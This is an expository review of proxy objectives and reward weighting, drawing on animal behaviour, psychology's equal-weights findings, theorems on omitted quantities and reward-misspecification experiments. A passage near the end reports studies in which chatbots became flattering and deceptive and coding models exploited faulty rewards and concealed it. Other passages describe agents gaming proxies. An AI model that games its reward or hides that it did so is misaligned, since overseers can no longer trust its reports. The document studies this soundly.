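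Ants and fish can respond to danger without knowing death rates. In Lima and Dill's account, the risk to an animal depends on how often it meets a predator, how likely a meeting is to be fatal and how long the animal is exposed. A biologist can measure all three, but the animal relies on whatever signs of them it can detect, such as light, distance to cover or a recent glimpse of a predator. Desert rodents feed less in the open when an experimenter turns up artificial lights, which suggests that they respond to light itself. One species of fruit bat stays in at full moon even when heavy cloud makes the night dark, so its behaviour follows the lunar cycle more closely than the danger.

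Spurrett finds the biologists' argument for a common currency at least superficially similar to the claim that an animal's mind must represent everything it chooses between on a single scale. But the biologists' argument can be true even if the claim about minds is false. Selection only had to produce drives whose combined effect was good enough where the animal's ancestors lived, which didn't require μ, g or f to be represented anywhere. Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure the common currency*, does propose a single scale inside the animal, suggesting that pleasure ranks bodily needs, such as warmth, food and water, when they conflict. Because he measures pleasure by the choices an animal makes, his proposal needs some other measure of pleasure before it can explain those choices.

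A designer faces the same problem. If the delivery company calculates how much speed is worth a given risk of a crash, it still has to attach the weight to something the robot's sensors can detect, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. That step relies on distance predicting danger as it did when the company made the calculation.

### Drives that follow the state of the body

A hungry animal takes more risks than a well-fed one. Lima and Dill describe sticklebacks feeding on swarms of water fleas. The densest part of a swarm offers the most food, but catching prey there takes so much attention that a fish is less likely to notice a predator. Hungry sticklebacks attack there, while partly fed ones keep to the edges. Great tits that have gone without food look up less often while they eat. Juncos, small American sparrows, start feeding in the dim light before dawn only if they are close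 to cover or their reserves are dangerously low.

Ludwig and Rowe's formula gives a reason for such changes. An animal in poor condition gains a lot from more food and has fewer expected offspring to lose than an animal in good condition. *Life stage shapes condition-dependent foraging under predation risk in an electric fish* calls this the asset protection principle and cites scorpions that forage more when in poor condition. Time of day can also change the weights. Ludwig and Rowe mention small birds in winter, which must eat enough by dusk to survive the night, so food matters more relative to everything else as dusk approaches.

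*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes a rule that could produce such changing weights. Each bodily quantity, such as water, energy or temperature, has a set point. The animal's drive is a single number that grows as these quantities move away from their set points, and its reward for an action is how much the action reduces the drive.

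A simple version adds up the squares of the distances. Suppose an animal is 5 units short of food and 6 units short of water, so its drive is 25 + 36 = 61. Each meal or drink reduces the matching shortage by 2 units. A drink would lower the drive to 25 + 16 = 41, for a reward of 20. A meal would lower it to 9 + 36 = 45, for a reward of 16. The animal therefore drinks first, after which eating brings the larger reward.

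| Short of food | Short of water | Reward for a meal | Reward for a drink | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 20 | Drinks |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 12 | Eats |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 12 | Drinks |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 | Eats |

An animal with fixed rewards of 16 for a meal and 20 for a drink would keep drinking until it starved. Under the squared rule, an animal that needs no water loses 4 in reward if it drinks, because drinking takes it past the set point.

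Keramati and Gutkin also show that if the animal discounts later rewards by a factor γ at each step, maximising the total of this reward is the same as minimising the discounted sum of its future drives. Suppose the drive is 10 and one action would remove it for good. With γ at 0.9, acting now gives a reward of 10 and acting one step later gives 9, so the animal does better by acting promptly. Without discounting, both give 10 and the animal has no reason to hurry.

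The rule closely resembles potential-based shaping, a kind of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged at any weight. If the potential is minus the drive, shaping gives a reward of the old drive minus γ times the new one. The homeostatic reward leaves out the γ. If it included γ, the rewards would cancel along every route and the animal would have no reason to eat. A small detail of a rule can therefore matter a great deal, even when the set points are right.

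To fix such a rule in advance, someone still has to choose the set points, the shape of the penalty, and the scale for comparing a unit of missing water with a unit of missing food. That scale is itself a weight, but an error in it does less damage than an error in a fixed reward. Suppose the rule gives water half the weight it should have. The animal then treats a shortage of 6 units of water as equal to a shortage of 3 units of food, and it lets itself get thirstier than it should. It still drinks, because the reward for drinking grows with the shortage. A delivery robot would be protected in the same way if its reward for charging rose as its battery ran down.

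The rule also has to include every circumstance that ought to change the animal's priorities. A hen of the red junglefowl, the wild relative of the domestic chicken, eats little and loses weight while she sits on her eggs, even with food beside the nest. A rule with a single set point for body fat would make her leave to eat, and the eggs would cool. The designer could lower the set point during incubation, but would have to know about incubation first. So a rule can replace many weights with a few constants, but it requires the designer to think of more circumstances in advance.

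Food takes time to digest, so an animal can't wait for its body to recover before it learns that eating was worthwhile. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, it estimates the effect of a meal from taste and other sensations in the mouth. This explains why rats learn less readily from food delivered straight into the stomach. The estimate is another weak point, because the animal's reward then depends on a proxy for nourishment, and a food can taste more nourishing than it is.

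### Old drives in new surroundings

Sea turtles hatch on beaches at night and find the sea by crawling towards the brightest part of the low horizon and away from tall dark shapes. On a natural beach this takes them to the water, because the sea reflects more light from the sky than the dunes do. Street lamps or hotels behind a beach can draw them inland, where many die of exhaustion or are killed by predators or traffic. *Artificial lighting and seafinding by loggerhead hatchlings* (Salmon and Witherington, 1995) found that lamps led hatchlings astray less on moonlit nights, when the lamps stood out less from their surroundings.

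Changing the weight the hatchlings give to brightness would not help them on a lit beach, because brightness there no longer indicates where the sea is. Mayflies have a similar problem with roads. They recognise water by the horizontally polarised light it reflects, and Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) showed in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* that asphalt can reflect such light more strongly than a stream does. The females lay their eggs on the road, where the eggs dry out.

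Ecologists call a place an ecological trap if animals like it at least as much as their other options but survive or breed less well there. Showing that a habitat is dangerous is therefore not enough to show that it is a trap. Boal and Mannan (1999) compared Cooper's hawks in the city of Tucson, Arizona, with hawks outside it. The city hawks nested readily, but about half of their nestlings died, compared with about one in twenty outside, so the city looked like a trap. Most of the deaths in the city came from a disease that the hawks caught by eating doves and pigeons. Mannan, Steidl and Boal (2008) later examined the whole population in *Identifying habitat sinks* and concluded that the city was not a drain on it. Food was plentiful, and enough hawks survived and bred to make up for the lost nestlings. The number of nestling deaths had given biologists a poor proxy for the hawks' fitness.

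Human appetite may be a case where the weights themselves have become wrong. In *Obesity: the protein leverage hypothesis*, Simpson and Raubenheimer (2005) propose that people regulate the amount of protein they eat more tightly than the amount of fat and carbohydrate. If the share of protein in their food falls, they eat more of everything to get enough. Someone who always ate the same amount of protein would take in 12% more energy if protein's share of their food fell from 14% to 12.5%.

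The squared rule shows what the weight on protein does here. Suppose a person needs 300 kilocalories a day from protein and 1,700 from everything else, and eats the amount that minimises

k × (300 − protein)² + (1,700 − everything else)²

where k is the weight on protein.

| Share of energy from protein | Daily intake if k = 1 | Daily intake if k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,942 | 2,301 |
| 15% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
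| 25% | 2,160 | 1,288 |

At 15%, the food contains the right mixture, and the person eats 2,000 kilocalories whatever k is. If everyone had always eaten such food, selection could not have favoured one value of k over another, and no experimenter could have discovered which value people had. The weight would matter only when the diet changed. Real diets have always varied, so selection must have had some influence on k. It would have had the least influence on how people respond to rare diets, such as one with unlimited food and little protein.

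Trials on people support the hypothesis in part. For *Testing protein leverage in lean humans* (2011), Gosby, Conigrave and colleagues gave 22 lean volunteers diets that looked and tasted much the same but contained 10%, 15% or 25% protein, for four days each. The volunteers took in 12% more energy on the 10% diet than on the 15% diet, mostly by eating more between meals. They ate no less on the 25% diet than on the 15% diet, although a strong appetite for protein should have made them stop sooner. *Protein leverage affects energy intake of high-protein diets in humans* (Martens, Lemmens and Westerterp-Plantenga, 2013) reports the opposite pattern in 12-day trials. Compared with a 15% protein diet, volunteers ate less on a 30% diet but no more on a 5% diet.

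Each trial therefore found a different half of the predicted effect. The foods differed, and 5% protein is so low that people may respond to it differently. The trials also lasted only days, while obesity develops over years. There is reasonably good evidence that protein affects how much people eat, but much weaker evidence that a change in its share of the diet explains why so many people gained weight.

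### Proxy failure

Unlike the hotels behind a turtle beach, which gain nothing by attracting hatchlings, snack makers gain when people eat more than they need. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) present a theory of cases like the snack makers' in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, an article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They argue that whenever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, pressure builds up that tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal.

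John and colleagues describe a regulator with a goal, a proxy that the regulator uses because it can't observe the goal directly, and agents that do better by scoring well on the proxy. One of their examples is colonial Hanoi, where officials who wanted fewer rats paid for rat tails, and residents cut off the tails and let the rats go on breeding. In another example, the regulator is a peahen. If she picks mates by their tails as a sign of health, selection favours males that grow impressive tails, whether or not they are healthy. Growing such a tail is a physical burden, which limits how misleading it can be as a sign of health. John and colleagues accept that proxy failure is often only partial because of limits like this.

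The theory fits processed food better than it fits street lamps. A company that keeps the recipes people eat most of will tend to find ones that stimulate more appetite than their nourishment warrants, even if nobody there intends it. Designers need different precautions for the two situations. When nobody is driving the change, measuring again can restore a proxy until the next change, but when somebody gains from a high score, the new proxy comes under pressure as soon as it is in use.

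The journal published commentaries with the article. Bridgers, Taliaferro and colleagues, in *Genies, lawyers, and smart-asses*, argued that the theory leaves out people who understand what someone wants and deliberately satisfy only the wording of the request. A more accurate measure might just give such an agent new wording to exploit, because the regulator's difficulty isn't a lack of information about the agent's performance. Higgins, Gillett and colleagues, in *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science*, pointed out a trade-off between how easy a proxy is to read and how faithfully it represents the goal. For example, a single questionnaire score is easy to compare across studies partly because it leaves out so much information.

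Applying one account to bureaucrats, peahens and brains is also somewhat strained. The officials in Hanoi had a goal and could notice that paying for rat tails was not reducing the number of rats. Selection gave a peahen her preference, and she can't inspect her offspring's fitness and switch to a better sign. When no one can notice that a proxy is failing, it improves only if animals that follow it leave fewer descendants than animals that follow another.

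### What the success of selection proves

Animals are the best working examples of agents that balance many proxy objectives in a complicated world, and their weights came from natural selection. This is good evidence that trial and error can find usable weights, but little evidence that calculation can't, because natural selection doesn't calculate. Birds' wings also evolved this way, yet engineers calculate most of the lift of an aircraft's wing before it flies.

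The experiments with chubs and bluegills are more directly relevant to whether weights can be calculated. Biologists used two measured rates to predict when a fish would move to a more dangerous site. But they had advantages that the designer of a new agent may not have. The fish already had working drives, so the biologists knew to measure food and predators, and they needed to predict only one choice in a tank. Nobody has used a description of a lake to derive the full set of drives that a bluegill needs to live there.

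Natural selection also looks better at setting weights than it is, because we see only the lineages whose drives worked well enough to survive. Their weights worked in the conditions their ancestors met, but the protein example shows that this success may be poor evidence about a weight those conditions seldom tested. A designer who tunes weights in a simulator has the same problem. If the simulated tasks never force the agent to choose between two objectives, tuning can't determine their relative weight.

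Natural selection could also fail often without endangering the species. A sea turtle lays around a hundred eggs in a nest, and very few hatchlings become adults even on a dark beach. A mutation that makes some of them crawl the wrong way does the species almost no harm, while a useful one can spread over thousands of years. On a lit beach, nearly every hatchling has the same drive and encounters the same lamps. Conservationists have not waited for a better drive to evolve, and they ask hotels to shield their lights or turn them off during the hatching season.

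## How much a wrong weight costs

A designer can often set the weights in advance if rough values are enough, so it matters how exact the weights have to be. The experiments with simulated agents did not settle this question.

### Equal weights in prediction

Much of the evidence that rough weights work comes from psychology. To predict something like a student's grades, psychologists multiply each piece of information about the student by a weight and add up the results, as a designer does with proxy objectives. They usually choose the weights by regression, which finds the weights that best fit past cases. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) argued that they could give every piece of information the same weight and lose very little accuracy.

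Suppose x is a test score and y is the grade a psychologist wants to predict, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The best prediction is βx, but the psychologist uses ax. The two predictions differ by (β − a)x, which has a variance of (β − a)². Because this is the square of the error in the weight, small errors make very little difference. An error of 0.1 leaves an extra 1% of the variation in grades unexplained, and an error of 0.2 leaves an extra 4%.

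With several unrelated variables, the losses add up. Wainer supposes that there are k variables, that the correct weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and that the psychologist uses 0.5 for all of them. He calculates an average loss of k/96 of the variation, but he leaves out a factor of two. The average squared error of each weight is 1/48, so the loss should be k/48. This is still modest, because the correct weights would explain 13k/48 of the variation on average, and equal weights lose about a thirteenth of that.

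*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared several ways of choosing weights on real data. The table shows correlations between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

| What was predicted | People's judgement | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights, on new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
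| Graduate students' first-year grades | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups of judges) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Dawes and his colleague Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each comparison, fixing only the direction of each variable's effect. On average, these did at least as well as the people. Equal weights did better, and for grades and ratings they also beat regression weights on new cases. Wainer explains that regression fits some of the chance patterns in its sample, and that a few unusual cases can change its weights a lot.

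For the diagnoses, however, regression clearly beat equal weights. There were 861 patients with 11 test scores each, but only 90 students with 10 variables each in the grade data. Dawes says regression needs 15 or 20 cases per variable before it beats equal weights, and the diagnosis data had far more than that, while the grade data had fewer.

Equal weights also require some knowledge. The psychologist has to know the direction of each effect and how much each variable usually varies, because adding a test score out of 800 to a grade average out of 4 would give the grades almost no influence. The variables should also not be negatively correlated. If two variables X and Y are unrelated, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. If people who are high on X tend to be low on Y, the correlation between the scores falls and can become negative.

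### From predicting to choosing

A psychologist judges a formula by how well it works across all the students, most of whom are unremarkable, whereas an agent that maximises a score looks only for the option with the highest score. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argued that this undermines the case for equal weights. Nobody needs weights to prefer a student who is better on every measure. Weights are needed to choose between students who are better on one measure and worse on another, and among those students the measures are negatively correlated, even if they are positively correlated among all applicants.

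McClelland supposes that the true weights on two attributes are 0.75 and 0.25. If the attributes are unrelated, scores with equal weights have a correlation of 0.89 with the true scores. But if the options lie along a quarter of a circle, like the delivery robot's trade-off curve before it got the faster motor, the attributes have a correlation of −0.93, and equal weights explain only about 12% of the variation in the true scores. In that case, once the larger true weight is above 0.58, ignoring the other attribute gives a better correlation than weighting the two equally.

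These correlations exaggerate the harm, because somebody who has to pick one option doesn't need to rank the others correctly. McClelland accepts that correlation is not quite the right test for decisions. On the same quarter circle, with true weights of 0.58 and 0.42, choosing with equal weights gives an option worth only 1.3% less than the best one, while ignoring the second attribute gives one worth 19% less. With true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the loss is 11% with equal weights and 5% if the second attribute is ignored. So rough weights can still work for choosing among the best options, but equal weights are no longer a safe default.

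Dawes and McClelland both discuss how the Denver police chose new handgun ammunition in the 1970s. The police wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and opponents feared worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts rate the available bullets for stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally. They found a bullet that was more effective and less harmful than the old one, and the city adopted it.

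Dawes counts this as a success for equal weights, but any positive weights would have favoured the new bullet over the old one. The weights mattered for choosing among the eight bullets on the trade-off curve. McClelland gives the correlation between stopping power and low risk of injury as −0.98, so someone who cared mostly about injuries would have had good reason to object to equal weights.

### Misweighting and omission compared

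An example from Neth makes it possible to compare the cost of a wrong weight with the cost of a missing one. Somebody values two things, say happiness (x) and beauty (y), and the true objective is x + y. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them to

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best outcome is 3.32 each of x and y, for a total of 6.64. Neth considers a proxy that leaves y out. Suppose instead that the designer includes both but gives x a weight of k and y a weight of 1, when the correct weights are equal. The agent then divides the 20 so that 2ˣ is k times 2ʸ.

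| Weight on x, relative to y | x | y | True total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | – |
| 1.1 | 3.39 | 3.25 | 6.64 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 3.91 | 2.32 | 6.23 | 6.2% |
| 10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 | 24% |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 36% |
| y left out | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 36% |

A weight three times too large loses 6%, and it has to be wrong by a factor of 19 to do as much harm as leaving y out. Small errors do little harm for the same reason as in prediction. At the best point, a small move along the trade-off curve gains about as much from x as it loses from y, so the total barely changes. Dawes calls this kind of optimum a flat maximum.

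A small error in a weight does little harm only if the trade-off curve bends. Suppose the trade-off is the straight line x + y = 10, and the true objective is √x + √y, so each extra unit of x or y is worth less than the one before. The best outcome is 5 of each, worth 4.47. The proxy x + y has the correct weights at that point, but it gives every point on the line the same score. If the designer uses 1.01x + y instead, the agent puts everything into x and gets 3.16. A 1% error in the weight therefore loses 29% of the best achievable value, as much as leaving y out of the proxy.

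This proxy has the wrong shape as well as the wrong weight. The agent's jump to one end of the line does harm because the true objective has diminishing returns and the proxy doesn't. If the true objective were also x + y, the agent would still jump but would lose nothing. With a proxy of 1.01√x + √y, the same error in the weight loses about 0.001%, and even a weight of 3 loses only 11%. A designer who can't find precise weights can therefore gain a lot by getting the shape of the reward roughly right. The squared rule for hunger and thirst protects an animal in a similar way.

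When the true objective is a weighted sum of the same quantities as the proxy, the size of the errors in the weights limits the harm they can do. Under the wrong weights, the agent's choice scores at least as well as the best option. Under the true weights, the best option can therefore beat the agent's choice by no more than the sum of each weight's error multiplied by the difference between the two options on that quantity.

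For example, suppose an intact parcel is really worth 10.1 metres per minute and the engineers use 9. The robot takes the cobbles instead of the pavement, and two more parcels break. The loss can be at most 1.1 × 2 = 2.2 points, and it is actually 0.2, because the pavement is worth 211 and the cobbles 210.8. When a small change in the weights changes the robot's choice, the options are often almost equally good. But the limit grows with the difference between the options, so the same error can cause a much larger loss if the robot finds a route that breaks a thousand parcels.

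### Theorems on missing quantities

*Avoiding the Midas Touch* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) examines when leaving something the designer values out of a proxy is bound to do harm. In the paper's model, the designer values several quantities and always prefers more of each. Raising any quantity uses up some of the limited resources, so there are trade-offs, and each quantity has a floor it can't fall below. The proxy covers only some of the quantities and rises with each of them. Everything varies continuously. The agent changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

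Their first theorem is that if this process settles at an outcome, every quantity missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

An outcome like this may still be good. The second theorem therefore adds a condition called compactness: for any level of the true objective, the set of outcomes that resources allow, ignoring the floors, and that achieve at least that level must be closed and bounded. Roughly speaking, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if optimising any such proxy can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes. For every omitted quantity and every level of the true objective, however bad, there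 is a floor so low that the agent ends up at that level or worse.

Neth's example meets the condition. Resources keep x below 4.33 however little y there is, so an agent that maximises x alone gains almost nothing by lowering y further once y is low. The total is 4.25 if y has a floor of 0 and −5.68 if the floor is −10, and it keeps falling without limit as the floor is lowered. An agent that weights x three times too heavily still gives y enough weight to stop lowering it at 2.32, where the total is 6.23. The theorems don't cover misweighting because they apply only to proxies that leave something out.

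Neth has two objections to the compactness condition. First, it doesn't guarantee any harm, because the floors may not be low. If x and y both start at 2, maximising x alone raises their total from 4 to 4.25. Second, it excludes every true objective that has a lowest possible value. Neth replaces x + y with a function that ranks outcomes the same way but always stays between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails, although the agent still ends up in the same corner and its designer still regrets it.

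Neth proposes two conditions instead.

- Minimal Balance requires that in every outcome that is best on the true objective, at least one omitted quantity is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to a best outcome.
- Actual Balance requires that some omitted quantity is above its floor at the start, and that every attainable outcome with that quantity at its floor is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than if the agent had done nothing.

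If x and y both start at 3, the total is 6 and Actual Balance holds, because no outcome with y at 0 is worth more than 4.25. If both start at 2, only Minimal Balance holds. Unlike compactness, Actual Balance depends only on how the true objective ranks outcomes, so nobody has to assign them exact values.

Assuming Actual Balance is close to assuming the conclusion it is meant to prove. Given that the omitted quantity ends up at its floor, the condition means only that the result is worse than the start. But a designer can still use it before training anything, by asking of each omitted quantity whether the world would be worse than it is today if that quantity fell as low as it could. For the delivery robot's formula, which ignores pedestrians, the answer is clearly yes.

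Neth also measures the loss in two ways, against the best possible outcome and against the starting point. When x and y start at 3, maximising x alone loses 2.40 by the first measure and 1.75 by the second. The first measure also gives the largest loss worth accepting to learn the true objective and maximise that instead.

None of these results predict when the harm will begin, because that depends on the path the agent takes. Suppose the agent starts with 3 of each and lowers y only when it has to.

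| x | y | True total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the agent uses spare resources, so the total rises with the proxy. After that it has to give up y to get more x, and it gives up two units of y for the last quarter of a unit of x. Pursuing a proxy past the point where the true objective starts to fall is called overoptimisation. A designer who stopped this agent at 3.58 would think the proxy was excellent.

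Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that omitting quantities from the proxy is harmless if the agent doesn't change them and the proxy otherwise matches the true objective. Neth replies that this is hard to arrange, since designers often omit a quantity because they can't measure it.

### Experiments with more capable agents

In 2022 Pan and colleagues tested how much harm faulty rewards do as agents become more capable. They wrote nine faulty proxies for simulations of traffic, epidemics and blood glucose, and for the Atari game River Raid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy, with the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

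| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | True score fell in larger networks | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| River Raid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
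| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Survival without shooting instead of points | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The first four faults are misweightings, and only one of them did harm, compared with four of the other five. This fits the arithmetic above, but it is weak evidence because Pan and colleagues chose the nine faults by hand, and no common scale exists for comparing faults such as underweighting lane changes and leaving out political cost.

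The count for misweighting is also uncertain. When Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on the misweighted River Raid reward, its true score rose at first and then fell. They later labeled some of the trained policies acceptable or problematic, leaving out unclear cases. For the two misweighted traffic rewards, they labeled 7 of 10 and 9 of 12 policies problematic, although the table records harm for only one of those rewards.

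The epidemic simulation shows how a capable agent can behave when its proxy omits part of the true objective. The agent adjusted social distancing rules, and its proxy covered health and the economy but not the political consequences of the rules, which the true objective included. The larger networks learned to impose strict rules early, before hospitals began to fill. This kept both infections and average restrictions low, but people would have had to accept severe rules with few signs of an outbreak.

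In four of the five harmful cases, the true score fell sharply once the network reached a certain size, and the agent's behaviour usually changed in kind. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. A weighted sum can produce such a sudden change even when the weights stay the same. Suppose an intact parcel is worth 20 and the engineers set its weight at 11. The robot correctly takes the pavement, which scores 220 to the cobbles' 218. A more capable robot then learns to race down a flight of steps at 150 metres per minute, arriving with 5 intact parcels and 30% charge. That scores 150 + 55 + 30 = 235, so it takes the steps, although the true objective gives them 280 and the pavement 310. The same wrong weight had done no harm before the robot could use the steps.

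Testing a proxy on ordinary behaviour gave little protection, because in most simulations runs that scored well on the proxy also tended to score well on the true objective, even when training on the proxy did harm. The correlation was weaker for trained agents than for agents early in training, but still high. The evidence from psychology is least useful to a designer here, because a correlation describes the cases somebody has sampled, and a more capable agent finds cases outside the sample.

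Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies without knowing their true scores, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller network that people had already approved. One detector ranked a harmful epidemic policy above an acceptable one 88% of the time, but its rate was only 57% on one of the traffic tasks, where guessing would give 50%. Every detector they tried did poorly on at least one task.

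### Overoptimisation of learned rewards

When a neural network learns the reward from people's judgements, as it does for many chatbots, the designer has no short list of weights to get wrong. The reward can still be wrong about particular answers, and an agent that searches hard enough will find them.

Suppose an AI system writes n answers and submits the one with the highest learned reward. An answer's true quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the learned reward equals it, except that one answer in a thousand is worthless but scores 12.

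| Answers to choose from | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 3.7 |

About 1% of attempts with 10 answers include a worthless one, compared with 63% of attempts with 1,000 answers. The learned reward rises with each row of the table, while true quality peaks and then falls sharply. Someone who checked the reward on a few hundred random answers would probably find nothing wrong with it.

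Researchers have seen the same pattern in practice. Pan and colleagues describe a study by Stiennon and colleagues (2020) in which a system that optimised its learned reward too far wrote summaries that people judged to be worse. They also describe a study by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) in which agents playing Atari games trained against a reward network that no longer received corrections, and ended up with high predicted scores but low actual ones. Neth cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), whose curves show the true score rising and then falling as optimisation continues.

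This can happen when a learned reward picks up on something that merely tends to accompany quality. Suppose thorough answers are usually longer, and the network learns to reward length. Neth points out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem covers this case, because it requires only that the proxy increase with the quantities it measures, whether or not anyone values them. If length and thoroughness draw on the same limited effort, maximising length drives thoroughness to its minimum, and the correlation that made length a reasonable proxy disappears.

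More recent work extends the concern to language models. Neth cites Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) as evidence that chatbots trained on users' feedback can become flattering and deceptive because users respond well to it, and Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) as evidence that language models exploit faulty rewards in coding tasks and conceal this. In both cases the reward measured the wrong thing. These findings make omission and bad measures look more serious than they did in 2022, but they don't test how precise a weight has to be.

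One defence is to train several reward networks and require an answer to do well on all of them, which Coste and colleagues tried in 2023. In the example above, two networks with unrelated mistakes would both overrate the same answer only one time in a million. But networks trained on the same people's judgements are likely to share some mistakes, and if they all fail to measure something that matters, adding more will not help. Karwowski and colleagues (2024) propose stopping training early instead. Neth thinks this is plausible, but someone has to notice that the true objective has started to fall, and the harm may take a while to appear.

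## Tuning weights by trial and error

In each round of tuning, a designer trains an agent, looks at what it does and changes the weights. Since every round requires a training run, the method is worthwhile only when the designer learns something from a run that they could not have worked out or did not think of beforehand.

### What a training run reveals

Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, describes how researchers at Sony rewarded an agent in the racing game Gran Turismo for progress along the track. Against a fast opponent, the agent learned to follow the other car, which gave it plenty of progress without the risk of a collision. The researchers then added a reward for overtaking. They could have found this flaw on paper by comparing the scores for following and overtaking, but only if somebody had thought that the agent might follow.

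A run also shows how quickly the agent learns and where it gets stuck. A description of the task doesn't include this information, but the experiments on optimal rewards showed that the best weights can depend on it.

Booth and colleagues asked the 24 practitioners in their survey how they judged each attempt. Eighteen watched the trained agent and 15 plotted some measure of performance. Six plotted the total reward under the function they were changing. This can mislead, because doubling every weight doubles the total without improving the agent's behavior.

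Seven of the practitioners had changed the reward to close a loophole, and 13 had changed it because the agent had stopped improving at a poor level. Closing a loophole corrects the description of the task, but changing the reward to get an agent past a plateau fits it to that agent, and the new weights may not suit another one. Yet 15 of the 24 had started from a reward function that someone else had written.

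### Rewards fitted to one learner

Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfitted if it beats an alternative with the learner (an algorithm and its settings) that the designer used, but loses to that alternative across the wider range of learners it might be used with. To see how common overfitting is, they used a version of Singh and colleagues' world with food and water, where a thirsty agent can't eat and the true score is the number of steps without hunger in a 200-step run.

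Booth and colleagues let the reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst take any of nine values. After removing the functions that plainly rewarded the agent for staying at the water, they had 5,196 reward functions left. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each function, then repeated this with other discount factors and another learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates).

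One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it with a discount factor of 0.8 averaged 47 steps without hunger per run, while those trained with a discount factor of 0.99 averaged 6.

Booth and colleagues compared whole rankings using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate gave values between 0.04 and 0.12. At 0.12, two settings rank a pair of reward functions in the same order only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

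They also compared Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN, using 107 reward functions that experts had written. PPO and A2C agreed somewhat, with a tau of 0.25, and the other pairs had taus between −0.08 and 0.13.

These figures probably overstate the problem. Many of the 5,196 functions are ones no designer would choose. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best, not only how easily an agent learns it. For example, a reward of 3 that is five steps away is worth 2.85 with a discount factor of 0.99 but only 0.98 with a factor of 0.8, so an agent with the lower factor would prefer an immediate reward of 1. Ten runs per function also leave a lot of noise, which makes rankings disagree. One function scored 46 steps per run with DDQN in the first experiment but about 28 when Booth and colleagues ran it 30 more times.

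Their retests of the best functions were more encouraging. The winner at the standard settings gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and 0.5 when it wasn't. This is the true objective multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05, so it ranks policies exactly as the true objective does. The table compares it with the winners at other settings, over 1,000 runs each.

| Setting changed from the standard | Winner at that setting (steps without hunger) | Rescaled true objective (steps without hunger) |
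|---|---|---|
| None | 49 (the same function) | 49 |
| Discount factor of 0.8 | 44 | 54 |
| Discount factor of 0.5 | 49 | 50 |
| Higher learning rate | 38 | 27 |

At the two lower discount factors, the winners were no better than the rescaled objective, so luck must have contributed to their first results. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 functions was the true objective, with a reward of 1 or 0. A reward close to the true objective therefore carried over fairly well, though it was clearly worse than the winners at the higher learning rate.

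### Thirty experts at work

Booth and colleagues then watched people design rewards for the same task. The 30 participants came from four American research universities, and most were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. They earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished among the ten best. The first 12 worked with a grid of 36 squares. The task proved hard, so the other 18 worked with a grid of 16.

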